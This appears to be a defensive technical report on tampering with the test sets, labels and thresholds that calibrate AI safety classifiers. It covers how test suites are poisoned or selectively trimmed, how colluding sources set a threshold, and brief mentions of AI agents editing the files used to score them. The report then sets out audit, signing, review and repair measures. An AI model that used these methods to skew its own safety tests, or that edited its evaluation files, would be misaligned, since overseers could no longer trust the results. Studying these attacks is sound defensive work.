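Qwen3Guard and WildGuard show a real and large drop. Llama Guard 3 caught roughly a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets, so the different mix of prompts explains its whole 26-point gap. Granite Guardian shows no clear drop. The models that scored best on public prompts dropped the most, as we would expect from overfitting.

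The new prompts may also be harder than the public ones, which would lower the scores even without overfitting. Young wrote them for the study and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

HiddenLayer, which sells protection against such attacks, describes how public datasets become outdated. Developers train their detectors on known attacks, so detection rates rise while attackers switch to new methods. Many datasets also come from hacking contests with narrow goals. In one collection of about 600,000 prompts, a large share are meant to make a chatbot say "I have been PWNED". A detector can become very good at catching that phrase without becoming much better at stopping real attacks.

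### Steering the collection on purpose

An insider who understands these effects can build a suite that makes a policy look better than it is, even though every case is genuine and correctly labeled. They might hire red-teamers who all use the same techniques, collect cases only in English, choose a public dataset that the preferred classifier's developers trained on, or stop collecting once the score looks good. Deliberate attacks on a validation set can work the same way, but this insider may never need to edit a file.

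Suppose the red team has written 1,000 harmful cases, and the classifier catches 850 of them. Someone cuts the set to 500 to reduce computing costs and keeps 450 caught cases and 50 missed ones. Measured recall rises from 85% to 90%, and the weak classifier passes the release gate.

If the company has kept all 1,000 cases, it can show that the cut wasn't random, because a random cut would produce a result this favourable less than once in 100,000 times. But an honest engineer who removed garbled or very long prompts might get the same result, since classifiers often miss such prompts. The company can't tell from the data whether the engineer did this or looked up the misses first and then found a rule that removed them.

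Cases that nobody collected are an even harder problem, because there is nothing to compare the suite with. If the harmful set has no requests in Swahili, the reason might be a small budget, a lack of Swahili speakers or a deliberate choice. Young faces a similar difficulty with Qwen3Guard and concedes that the results can't prove its developers trained it on test prompts, because an unfamiliar style of prompt could also have caused the drop.

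Evidence of intent is more likely to come from the order of events, such as whether the person had seen the classifier's results before choosing the cases and whether they gave a reason at the time. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, makes part of this easier to check. It keeps all variants of a case in the same split and publishes checksums, short codes that change if a file is altered, so anyone can detect later changes to the split. The checksums don't show why the developers chose those cases.

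### Why operators still need curated suites

Replacing the curated suite with a random sample of traffic would remove some of these problems, but the sample would contain very few of the requests that matter most. If one request in 100,000 seeks help with a biological weapon, a company would have to review about 50 million requests to find 500 such cases. It would also have to recognise them, and the ones its guardrail misses are the hardest to find. Some attacks might not appear in the sample until one has succeeded.

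Rare attacks also have little effect on averages over all traffic. Biswas proves this for calibration error, which measures how far a detector's stated probabilities are from how often attacks really occur. If a detector confidently misses m attacks among N cases, those misses add at most m/N to the average error, which is small when most cases are harmless. For scams and misinformation in documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an average error of only 0.06, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.91. Someone has to collect attacks deliberately to measure the error on them.

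Public suites also let outsiders check a vendor's claims by rerunning the tests. HiddenLayer criticizes public datasets but still calls them essential for transparency.

The case for curated suites is therefore strong for harmful requests but weaker for harmless ones, because ordinary traffic contains plenty of them. Where the harmless cases come from also matters for agents. One detector Liu tested flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in a second simulation. Liu recommends measuring false positives on the agent's own tool outputs, which a company can collect without waiting for an attack.

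## Controlling changes to tests and data

Operators who rely on curated suites have to control how those suites change. A team would normally start by recording each change, which takes little effort, and then require approval for changes. Finally, it would build limits into the tuning rule so that even an approved change can't move the policy far.

### Owners, histories and snapshots

Each of the eleven artifacts in the threat model needs a named owner and a history showing who changed it, when and why. Companies usually have this for code, but often not for grader prompts or thresholds that staff set on a dashboard. Each person or program that can change an artifact also needs a separate identity, because otherwise a nightly script and three AI agents may all appear in the history as the same build account. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a draft set of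 security controls, suggests unshared identities for training pipelines and monitoring agents.

The history of a test set should record where each case came from, when the company collected it, who labelled it and which script selected it. Without these details, the history of a benign set may show only that an import script added 300 rows on a particular date. ETSI's standard similarly requires developers to record the web address and collection time of public training data, according to AI News.

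An administrator can rewrite an ordinary version history. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, therefore recommends a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones. Chats stored in the ledger couldn't be deleted, so if the benign set contains chats that the company may later have to delete for privacy reasons, the company can keep the text in ordinary storage and record only the changes in the ledger.

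Records discourage people who would be named in them from making bad changes, and they make a later investigation much easier, but they don't block a bad change. Setting them up probably takes our company a few days of engineering.

Next, the company saves a snapshot of the exact test sets, labels, grader prompts, scripts and settings behind each released version of the policy. It calculates a hash, a kind of checksum, for each file. Someone with a private key then signs the list of hashes, along with the threshold and the version number. If a file no longer matches its hash, the calibration script will not run. Similarly, NSA recommends that developers abort a training run and audit the database if the database fails its certificate check.

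Snapshots stop people from swapping files after approval. Swapping is a danger for datasets made of links, because anyone who buys an expired domain controls the content at its links. The NSA estimates that an effective attack on one large image collection could cost as little as $60. A hash taken when the company approved the content would expose the change.

Snapshots also limit how AI agents can affect release tests. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends that evaluators prevent agents from editing the files used to score them. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, typically restores its tests to their original state before scoring. Our company can do the same by running release tests from the signed snapshot instead of the agent's working copy. If an agent changes an expected outcome, the change then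 won't affect the release until someone approves a new snapshot.

A signature doesn't show that the data were good when they were signed. Jia Tan, who put a backdoor in xz, was a maintainer and could sign its releases. Signing also does little if the build account holds the key, because whoever steals the account can sign too. The main burden is managing the keys, since a few thousand prompts take up almost no storage.

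### Approval by a second person

Reviewers have limited time, so they should check deletions, relabelled cases and threshold changes first. In the earlier examples, an attacker could get a weak version approved by deleting 28 cases or change the winning candidate by relabelling eight, while an attacker who could only add cases needed 250. A second person should also review changes to grader prompts and filtering scripts, because one edit can affect every case.

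The reviewer needs to see the effects of a change as well as the change itself. A tool could recalculate the threshold and the recall for each category of harm, and list every case whose verdict has changed. NIST's draft calls for this kind of impact analysis, including for the data pipeline, because minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour.

Requiring a second approval stops an insider, a thief with one stolen account or an overeager agent from acting alone. It fails if two people collude or if reviewers approve whatever they receive, and it is weak against borderline relabelling, where each change is defensible. If our company makes 40 such changes a month and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them will take about seven hours a month. Reviewers are unlikely to read 500 relabelled cases carefully, so the company should split up large batches or have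 someone relabel a sample without seeing the proposed labels.

A person should review at least these changes. If an AI reviewer is built on the same model as the agent that proposed a change, it may make the same mistakes, and hidden instructions in a test case could influence both.

#### Separating test writers from developers

Review works badly when the reviewer wants the release to pass, as the people who train a classifier usually do. Another group should therefore own the release suite, the grader and the gate. Banks have long faced a similar problem with the models they use to measure risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued in April 2026, warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop a model and those that validate it. It calls for "effective challenge" by people who have the expertise to criticise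 a model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. Standing is easy to overlook, but a test team provides much less protection if it can report a bad score and can't delay the release.

The guidance isn't binding and excludes generative AI. It also says that good validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on who reports to whom. For newer systems, the OCC (2026), one of the three regulators, has published a framework for bank examiners, which suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. By that standard, our biology guardrail needs more independent validation than a filter for rude language.

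A company with three engineers can't have separate development and testing teams, but it can still prevent whoever trained the classifier from editing the release suite, and pay an outsider to write some of the cases. Separation can also cause problems in larger companies, because testers who don't know what changed may test the wrong things. Developers should therefore be able to propose cases but not remove them. Separation also fails if one AI agent works for both groups and can edit both sets of files, so each group's agents should have access only to that group's data.

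### Limits in the tuning rule

Approvals depend on people paying attention, but a limit written into the calibration script or the release gate applies on every run. Someone still has to protect the script from unauthorized changes.

#### Caps on each source

With a 1% false-alarm target, a benign set of 5,000 cases allows 50 false alarms, and each planted case that outscores the genuine ones uses one of them. A source that supplies 1% of the set can use the whole allowance, and one more case lets it set the threshold. A cap on each untrusted source has to be below 1%, and preferably well below, as the table shows. The table's recall figures come from the earlier bell-curve model, in which recall is 75% without an attack.

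| Cap per source | Cases per source | Real false positive rate if one source attacks | Recall if one source attacks | Colluding sources needed to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | almost zero | about 30% | 2 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 0.5% | 66% | 3 |
| 0.2% | 10 | 0.8% | 72% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.9% | 74% | 11 |

Sources can collude by combining their shares. If each source is capped at 0.2%, five of them can use up the whole 1% allowance for false alarms, and a sixth lets them choose the threshold. A stricter target makes collusion easier. With a 0.1% target, a set of 5,000 cases allows only five false alarms, so six accounts could set the threshold with one case each.

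How well the cap works therefore depends on how the company defines a source. Anyone can open 11 free accounts, but getting 11 paying business accounts is harder. Our company should count by customer or verified identity where it can, and group accounts that appear to belong together.

The company could instead keep the total share of untrusted material below 1%, which would stop any number of colluding accounts from setting the threshold. But then live traffic could supply at most 49 of the 5,000 cases, and the threshold would suit the curated prompts instead of real users. Capping each source at 0.2% also has drawbacks. The company needs at least 500 sources to fill the set, and a supplier that delivers 1,000 cases at once has to be treated as trusted, so someone must check its high-scoring cases by hand.

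#### Minimum scores for each category

A release gate can require a minimum recall in every category of harm, but if the minimum is too strict, good versions will fail by chance. Suppose a classifier truly catches 95% of harmful requests in each of 20 categories, and the gate tests each category on 40 random cases. With a minimum of 90%, the classifier has about a 63% chance of failing in at least one category. With a minimum of 80%, the chance is about 0.3%, and a classifier whose recall collapses in any category will still fail.

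An attacker can get around a minimum score by adding easy cases. A version that catches 30 of 40 cases scores 75% and fails the 80% minimum, but if the attacker adds ten easy cases and it catches them all, it scores 40 out of 50 and passes. The gate should therefore calculate category scores on a set of cases to which nobody can add easy ones.

#### A locked core

A locked core is a group of test cases that nobody can edit, delete or relabel through the normal change process. Our company might lock 300 harmful and 1,000 benign cases and require owners from two teams to approve any change to them. New cases go into the wider suite, and a release has to pass both the core alone and the whole suite.

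The benign cases in the core can also be used to limit how high the threshold goes. The script calculates one threshold from these cases and another from the full benign set, and stops if the full set's threshold is higher by more than a fixed margin. Comparing each new threshold with the one from the previous release would be weaker, because many small rises could add up. The margin has to allow for chance variation in the threshold, since a 1% target allows only ten false alarms among 1,000 benign cases, so a few cases can shift it.

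Locking the core also preserves any mistakes in it, including cases an attacker has already planted, so someone should read all of it first, which takes about 22 hours at a minute per case. The core also becomes less useful over time, as its attacks become outdated and developers gradually tune the classifier to it. When the company revises its policy, it will have to unlock some cases to change their expected outcomes, and an attacker would probably choose that moment to propose other changes.

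#### A delay before new cases count

Delaying changes is useful because attackers can exploit a predictable schedule. Wikipedia publishes copies of its content twice a month at known times, so an attacker could make malicious edits just before a copy, leaving editors no time to revert them. The NSA cites an analysis that found attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agency recommends copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for people to review them.

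A company that samples chats on the first of every month has the same weakness. It can sample on random days and wait, say, 30 days before new benign cases affect the threshold. During that time it may ban some fake accounts for other reasons and discard their cases. The delay resembles the month-old traffic pool that Newsome and colleagues proposed for Polygraph, and an attacker can defeat it by waiting.

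Delaying new test cases slows adaptation, so the company shouldn't delay all of them. Once someone has confirmed that a new jailbreak is harmful, it can go straight into the regression suite as a case the next version must block. It should still wait before counting towards overall recall, because adding many easy jailbreaks would make a weak version look better.

### What to publish and what to seal

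OpenAI publishes some of its test material and keeps the rest private. It released its teen safety policies and their validation files and invited outsiders to contribute, but it notes that the policies don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards.

Publication lets outsiders check things the company hasn't. ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools, describes a hackathon where participants tested gpt-oss-safeguard with policies and prompts in languages other than English, particularly for humanitarian work. Publishing records also helps. SWE-bench, the coding benchmark, hosts logs of the agents' attempts, so when people discovered a loophole involving the tasks' git history (the record of past changes to the code), outsiders could use the logs to assess how it had affected the leaderboard, as CAISI notes.

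Sealed test cases are kept hidden, so developers can't tune to them and attackers can't search them for gaps. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a programme of sealed tests that NIST launched in 2026. Developers submit models, NIST runs them on data the developers haven't seen, and the scores are public. The first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics and video. The programme doesn't test guardrails yet, but an outside body could test them in the same way. But outsiders can't find wrong labels in a sealed set.

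Our company could publish its labelling guide, its testing method and a sample of cases, while keeping private the release suite, the grader prompts and any bypass it hasn't fixed. CAISI similarly suggests sharing a representative subset of tasks from evaluation logs and keeping a held-out set. But attackers can use a representative sample of a guardrail's test suite to work out what the suite is missing. If 300 randomly chosen cases include none in Swahili, attackers can infer from the rule of three that Swahili probably makes up less than 1% of the suite. The company should look for such gaps before it publishes the sample.

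Outsiders can propose changes to public files, so a developer who uses OpenAI's teen safety files should save a copy, record its hash, and review each update before adopting it.

#### Rotating holdouts and markers

A sealed holdout loses value each time the company uses it, since every score reveals a little about its cases. The company can prepare several holdouts and retire one after each major release. Retired cases go into the validation set or the regression suite. If someone leaks a holdout, the damage lasts only until the company retires that holdout.

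Rotating holdouts is one of the more expensive measures, because replacing 500 harmful cases every quarter means writing and labelling 2,000 a year. Scores also become harder to compare, since at 90% recall two random sets of 500 can differ by nearly four percentage points by chance. Running the old version on the new set as well solves most of this problem. Rotation doesn't help if all the holdouts come from a source that an attacker has poisoned. A holdout is no longer fully sealed if the company sends it to an outside vendor's model for grading, because the vendor then has a copy.

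A company can detect some leaks of a test file by putting a canary, a long random string, in every copy. To check whether a language model has trained on the file, the company compares the probability the model gives the canary with the probabilities it gives other random strings of the same length, as the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) explains. If the canary is more probable than all of 999 other strings, the chance of that happening without a leak is one in 1,000. The check requires access to the model's probabilities, and it mainly catches accidental leaks, because anyone who wants to hide a leak can delete the canary.

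Another post, tianpan.co's *The Watermark Your Eval Set Still Needed* (2026), recommends putting a fingerprint inside each case, so that a model that memorises the case also memorises the fingerprint. The fingerprint could be an unusual invented detail, which is harder to remove than a label. Our company could also mark each contractor's copy differently to help trace a leak. It should mark both benign and harmful cases. Otherwise, a classifier trained on a leaked file could score well by learning to treat the fingerprint as a sign of harm.

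A safety classifier that only returns a score can't output a memorised string, so the company can instead test it on a new set of cases written to match the original set's mix and difficulty. If the classifier does much better on the original set, it was probably trained on it, although the new set may just be harder. Neither checking for a memorised string nor comparing scores detects an attacker who reads the file to find gaps and never trains anything on it.

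### What official guidance covers

Official guidance covers records and access fairly well but offers little on tuning rules. NSA's advice on hashes and on tracking where data came from applies to AI data in general, but its advice on signatures is narrower, naming datasets used in training and in other processes "that affect model parameters". Choosing a blocking threshold doesn't change the classifier's parameters, so a company that takes this wording literally might sign its training data and leave its benign set unsigned. Elsewhere, NSA asks for new data and user feedback to get the same protection as training data, which supports a broader reading.

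NSA doesn't recommend source caps, category minimums or limits on thresholds. Its closest suggestion, for data collected from the web, is to trust an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. Like a source cap, this forces an attacker to control many sources. NSA also suggests outnumbering poisoned training examples with clean ones, which is a weak defence if Souly and colleagues are right.

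NIST covers test data more explicitly. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, adapts NIST's advice on secure software to AI. It adds a practice of confirming the integrity of training, testing, fine-tuning and alignment data before use, according to ai-era.pages.dev's summary, *NIST SP 800-218A*.

NIST's draft overlay, published in January 2026, is more detailed. It adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to predictive AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. A safety classifier is a similar kind of system. The draft includes data and pipeline configurations in the baseline that an organisation controls, and proposes controls on who can make changes, on data integrity and on provenance. Separation of duties isn't on the draft's lists of controls, but NIST describes those lists as incomplete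 and assumes that organisations already follow its moderate security baseline, which includes separation of duties. NIST expects organisations to deploy only models that meet their quality metrics, but the draft doesn't discuss tampering with the tests behind those metrics.

NIST planned to release a full draft by mid-2026, but in October its project page still had only the January outline. The page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), after an executive order changed the government's term for AI. It lists training and test data and configuration settings among the components to protect.

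Other guidance has clearer gaps. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing from its July document on good evaluation practice. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, doesn't yet link any asset to the attack that ATLAS calls *Erode Dataset Integrity*. For now, a company that wants numerical limits in its tuning rule will have to choose them itself.

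## Checking for tampering and repairing the policy

An auditor starts by comparing the test set's current files with the snapshot saved at the last trusted release, and lists every case that was added, removed, relabelled or reworded. Each case needs a permanent number, because otherwise a reworded case looks like a deletion and an unrelated addition. The comparison should also cover the threshold, grader prompts, filtering scripts, expected outcomes and the list of skipped cases.

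The auditor should work on a machine that the build account can't write to and use a comparison script from outside the pipeline. Comparing the current files with a much older snapshot also helps, because small removals can add up over many releases.

A busy company's list of changes will be long, and most of them will be legitimate. To find suspicious ones, the auditor checks how the released classifier does on the changed cases. Suppose 28 of our company's 500 harmful cases have disappeared, and the classifier misses 15% of the original 500. If the removals were random, the classifier would miss about four of the 28. If it misses all 28, the removals weren't random, and the auditor checks the change record to see who made them and why.

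A company that never saved snapshots can sometimes reconstruct them from backups and suppliers' original deliveries. Old test reports also help because they often show how many cases ran.

### Recalculating without each source

Comparing snapshots doesn't reveal cases that were already bad when they were added. To check the benign set for such cases, the auditor can recalculate the threshold several times, leaving out a different source each time.

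Suppose our company has 1,000 benign cases from each of five sources and allows a 1% false positive rate. The guardrail blocks 50 of the 5,000 cases, as intended, but 45 of the 50 come from one source. The other four sources have five blocked cases out of 4,000, so their false positive rate is 0.125%. The table uses the earlier bell-curve model, with benign scores centred on 0 and harmful scores on 3.

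| Benign set | Threshold | False positive rate on the other four sources | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sources | 3.02 | 0.125% | about 49% |
| Without the odd source | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |

Leaving out any of the other four sources raises the threshold instead. The limit then allows 40 false alarms among 4,000 cases, but all 45 high-scoring cases from the odd source are still there.

Some imbalance is normal. If the five sources are alike, each should supply about ten of the 50 blocked cases, and the chance that at least one supplies 18 or more is about 3%.

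This check can fail if an attacker controls two sources. If each contains 45 planted cases with very high scores, leaving out one source still leaves 45 planted cases, more than the 40 false alarms allowed, so the attacker still sets the threshold. The auditor should also leave out pairs of sources, which takes ten more calculations. Repeating the check with cases grouped by import date or labeller could expose an attack spread across many suppliers.

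### Unusual but honest sources

The odd source might be a hospital whose staff often ask about pathogens. Its questions would score high because the classifier handles medical language badly. If the company dropped the hospital's cases and lowered the threshold, the guardrail would block at least 4.5% of the hospital's harmless questions.

To find out, someone who doesn't work on the classifier should read the 45 cases. Harmful requests labelled as benign indicate an attack or careless labelling. If the cases are harmless, the next step is to score a fresh random sample of the hospital's traffic. If the hospital regularly asks such questions, about 4.5% should again score above the old threshold, while a batch that someone planted once should not recur.

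Who submitted the cases, when, and how similar the cases are can also help reveal tampering. Forty-five questions from 40 established accounts over six months are probably genuine, while the same number of near-copies from three new accounts in one week probably aren't, even if every label is correct.

Cases from an honest source should be weighted by that source's share of real traffic. If the hospital supplies a fifth of all harmless requests, the higher threshold is the right one for a 1% limit, and the classifier's recall at that limit really is 49%. If the hospital supplies 2%, its cases should get 2% of the weight. The company could also give verified hospital accounts their own threshold, or train the classifier on more medical questions.

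### Checking against clean data

The company can also compare suspicious cases with a small set that it believes is clean. Many defences against poisoned training data rely on such a set. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five of these defences in *META-SIFT*, first with a clean trusted set and then with one that contained some poisoned examples.

| Defence and its task | Bad examples in the trusted set | Measure | Result with a clean set | Result with bad examples |
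|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD: recognise backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | Ranking score (50% is chance) | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attacks that still work | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attacks that still work | 12.58% | 81.82% |
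| MW-Net: train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

With one bad image in 100, the frequency detector did far worse than guessing, which would have found half of the poisoned images. The other defences were less fragile. Only I-BAU's result fits Zeng and colleagues' claim that performance collapses when less than 1% of the trusted set is bad. MW-Net's accuracy was still well above the 70% achieved by training without a defence, even though one-fifth of its trusted set was bad.

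Keeping a trusted set clean is hard. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies to examine image sets that were each 10% poisoned, covering 16 kinds of attack. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, and 11% when the attacker had changed both labels and images. When only the images had changed, they missed over 86%, hardly better than guessing. The study didn't include text, but people usually catch mistakes like a weapons request labelled as benign.

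Automated methods also performed poorly, and several did worse than random selection. In the worst case, a method selected 100 images from the class under attack as clean, and all 100 were poisoned. Random selection would have included about ten poisoned images.

Zeng and colleagues' tool, META-SIFT, splits a dataset so that a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. It selected 1,000 images with none poisoned against every attack they tried. It assumes that poisoned examples are a minority, and it could reliably select only about 5% of a dataset as clean.

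META-SIFT did less well in later tests. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried it in a setting where developers reuse an existing model and retrain only its last layers. META-SIFT let poisoned images into the "clean" set even when the attacks were simple. The paper's own method selected 1% of each class, and the selection was fully clean in 212 of 225 tests. Expanding the selection was riskier. Against one attack, a set of 500 images contained no poisoned ones, but a set of 2,500 contained 82.

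In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) gave the defender two confirmed poisoned images and 20 clean ones. In their main tests on one image collection, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average, but on a second collection it found only about half. When they used META-SIFT to filter out poisoned images, it found at most 105 of the 500, though its designers built it to select clean ones. An auditor who confirms that someone planted a case should therefore keep it to help find others.

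The mix of clean examples mattered more than their number. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean images when it had two clean examples from every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues chose the examples at random from the whole collection. Similarly, a trusted set with no medical questions could make an honest hospital look suspicious.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that inspecting and filtering language models' training data can fail even when the defender knows how the attack works. They recommend combining records of where data came from with audits of whole datasets and of trained models.

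These studies all concern training data. Tuning data are easier to audit in one respect, because the auditor can measure how a group of cases shifts the threshold before deciding whether the cases are bad. But our company's locked core is also a trusted set, and in a core of 1,000 benign cases, 11 planted ones would be enough to control the threshold. So the company also needs evidence from outside its test files.

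### Comparing test results with live traffic

The live block rate, which is the share of all requests that the guardrail blocks, is easy to obtain and includes every false alarm. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Our company's guardrail would block about 1.07% of traffic at a threshold of 2.33 and about 0.17% at 3.02, yet the calibration script reports a 1% false positive rate at both thresholds. A live block rate far below the tested false positive rate means that the benign set scores higher than real harmless traffic, either because someone tampered with the set or because it was unrepresentative to begin with.

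The block rate is a very poor measure of missed harm. If the false positive rate stayed at 1% and recall fell from 75% to zero, the block rate would fall only from 1.07% to 1.00%. Harm that gets past the classifier looks like ordinary traffic in this count, as Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification*.

#### Fresh cases from another team

To measure missed harm directly, the company needs newly labelled cases, collected by a team that hasn't seen the suite and doesn't report to the people who tune the policy. The company then runs both the current policy and the last trusted version on these cases.

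A drop in recall from 75% to 49% would be obvious with 100 harmful cases, since the standard error is at most five percentage points. Detecting a five-point drop takes several hundred harmful cases. In Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, audits with 300 labels left a standard error of three to seven points on recall, because recall is measured only on the harmful cases. Like other tests, fresh cases can also miss a backdoor.

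#### Estimating errors without labels

Labelling is slow, so Sandoval and Topcu developed a monitor that watches for errors between audits. They train two probes on the safety classifier's internal activity, one for its "safe" verdicts and one for its "unsafe" verdicts. Each probe estimates the chance that a verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy. The probes need labelled examples only for training, so they can run on unlabelled live traffic. The monitor raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become persistently more common than in normal traffic.

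The monitor was tested on Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding prompts from a category of harm that the probes hadn't been trained on. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs, which covered ten categories. In the median run, the added category made up 11.5% of traffic when the alarm was raised. Many real attacks would never reach that share, so a monitor like this would probably detect a large campaign but not a few requests about weapons. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on normal traffic.

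After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu's system retrains the probes on freshly labelled cases. It accepts the update if recall and overblocking on other fresh cases are within five points of their earlier levels, which happened in 79 of 100 episodes. Many of these repairs made little difference, since recall improved in only 44 of the 79.

The baseline can also drift, because the system treats the new mix of traffic as normal after each accepted repair. When Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in a row, one baseline ended up more than half attack material, and in two of five sequences a later campaign raised no alarm. A patient attacker might exploit this, although their experiments simulated changes in traffic rather than an adversary trying to fool the monitor.

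The method requires access to the classifier's internal activity, which a company that rents its guardrail usually doesn't have. The method's labelled examples also need the same protection as other tuning data, because wrong labels would train the probes to treat wrong verdicts as correct.

### Repairing the policy

Once the company has good reason to suspect tampering, it should freeze releases and stop scheduled recalibration so that the bad cases can't affect another version. It should also suspend write access for any account involved.

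The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, advises making forensic copies before containing an attack. Microsoft recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel, because a gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees one. Our company can do both, since copying the test files, settings, logs and deployed classifier should take only minutes.

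The company then restores the newest snapshot from before the first suspicious change, or an older one if nobody can date that change. It has to restore the classifier and threshold together, because a threshold is meaningful only for the classifier that produced the scores. The old version may lack protection against recent jailbreaks, so the company may need temporary filters to block them. Microsoft considers block lists useful in an emergency but a poor permanent solution, because attackers adapt.

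What the company has to redo next depends on what the attacker changed.

| What the attacker changed | What the company redoes |
|---|---|
| Training data | Retrain on trusted data, then recalibrate, rerun selection and repeat the release tests |
| Benign set | Recalibrate every candidate, rerun selection and repeat the release tests |
| Validation cases or labels | Rerun selection, including the candidates that lost, and repeat the release tests |
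| Grader prompt | Grade stored answers again, then repeat every decision that used the grades |
| Harmful set or expected outcomes | Repeat the release tests for every version since the change, and any calibration or selection that used these cases |

The company must recalibrate after retraining, because retraining changes the scores, and compare candidates after that, because a new threshold can change which one performs best. Retraining should start from data that predate the attack, because a few dozen poisoned examples missed in a clean-up could be enough to preserve a backdoor.

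Rolling back also removes legitimate improvements to the test set. Reviewers can restore these in small batches, recalculating the threshold and recall after each one. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends returning to service in phases with extra monitoring. Microsoft keeps monitoring after each stage of a repair, since an AI system's behaviour varies and a single passed test doesn't show that a fix works.

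#### Reviewing past traffic

The company still has to find out what got through while the bad policy was live. It can run stored traffic through the repaired policy and list the requests that the repaired policy blocks but the bad one allowed.

In the worked example, these are the requests that score between 2.33 and 3.02. If there are a million requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, about 9,000 a day would fall in this range, and roughly 260 of those would be harmful. Reviewers should start with the highest scores, because about 9% of requests near the top of the range are harmful, compared with about 1% near the bottom. They can leave until last the requests that the main model refused.

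This review is possible only if the company kept the traffic. Microsoft warns that minimal logging and short retention protect users' privacy but also limit what investigators can reconstruct. It advises companies to settle this trade-off before an incident. Our company could delete the text of chats on its usual schedule but keep their scores for longer. If it found the problem late, it could still count the requests that the bad threshold had let through, though it wouldn't know what users had asked for.
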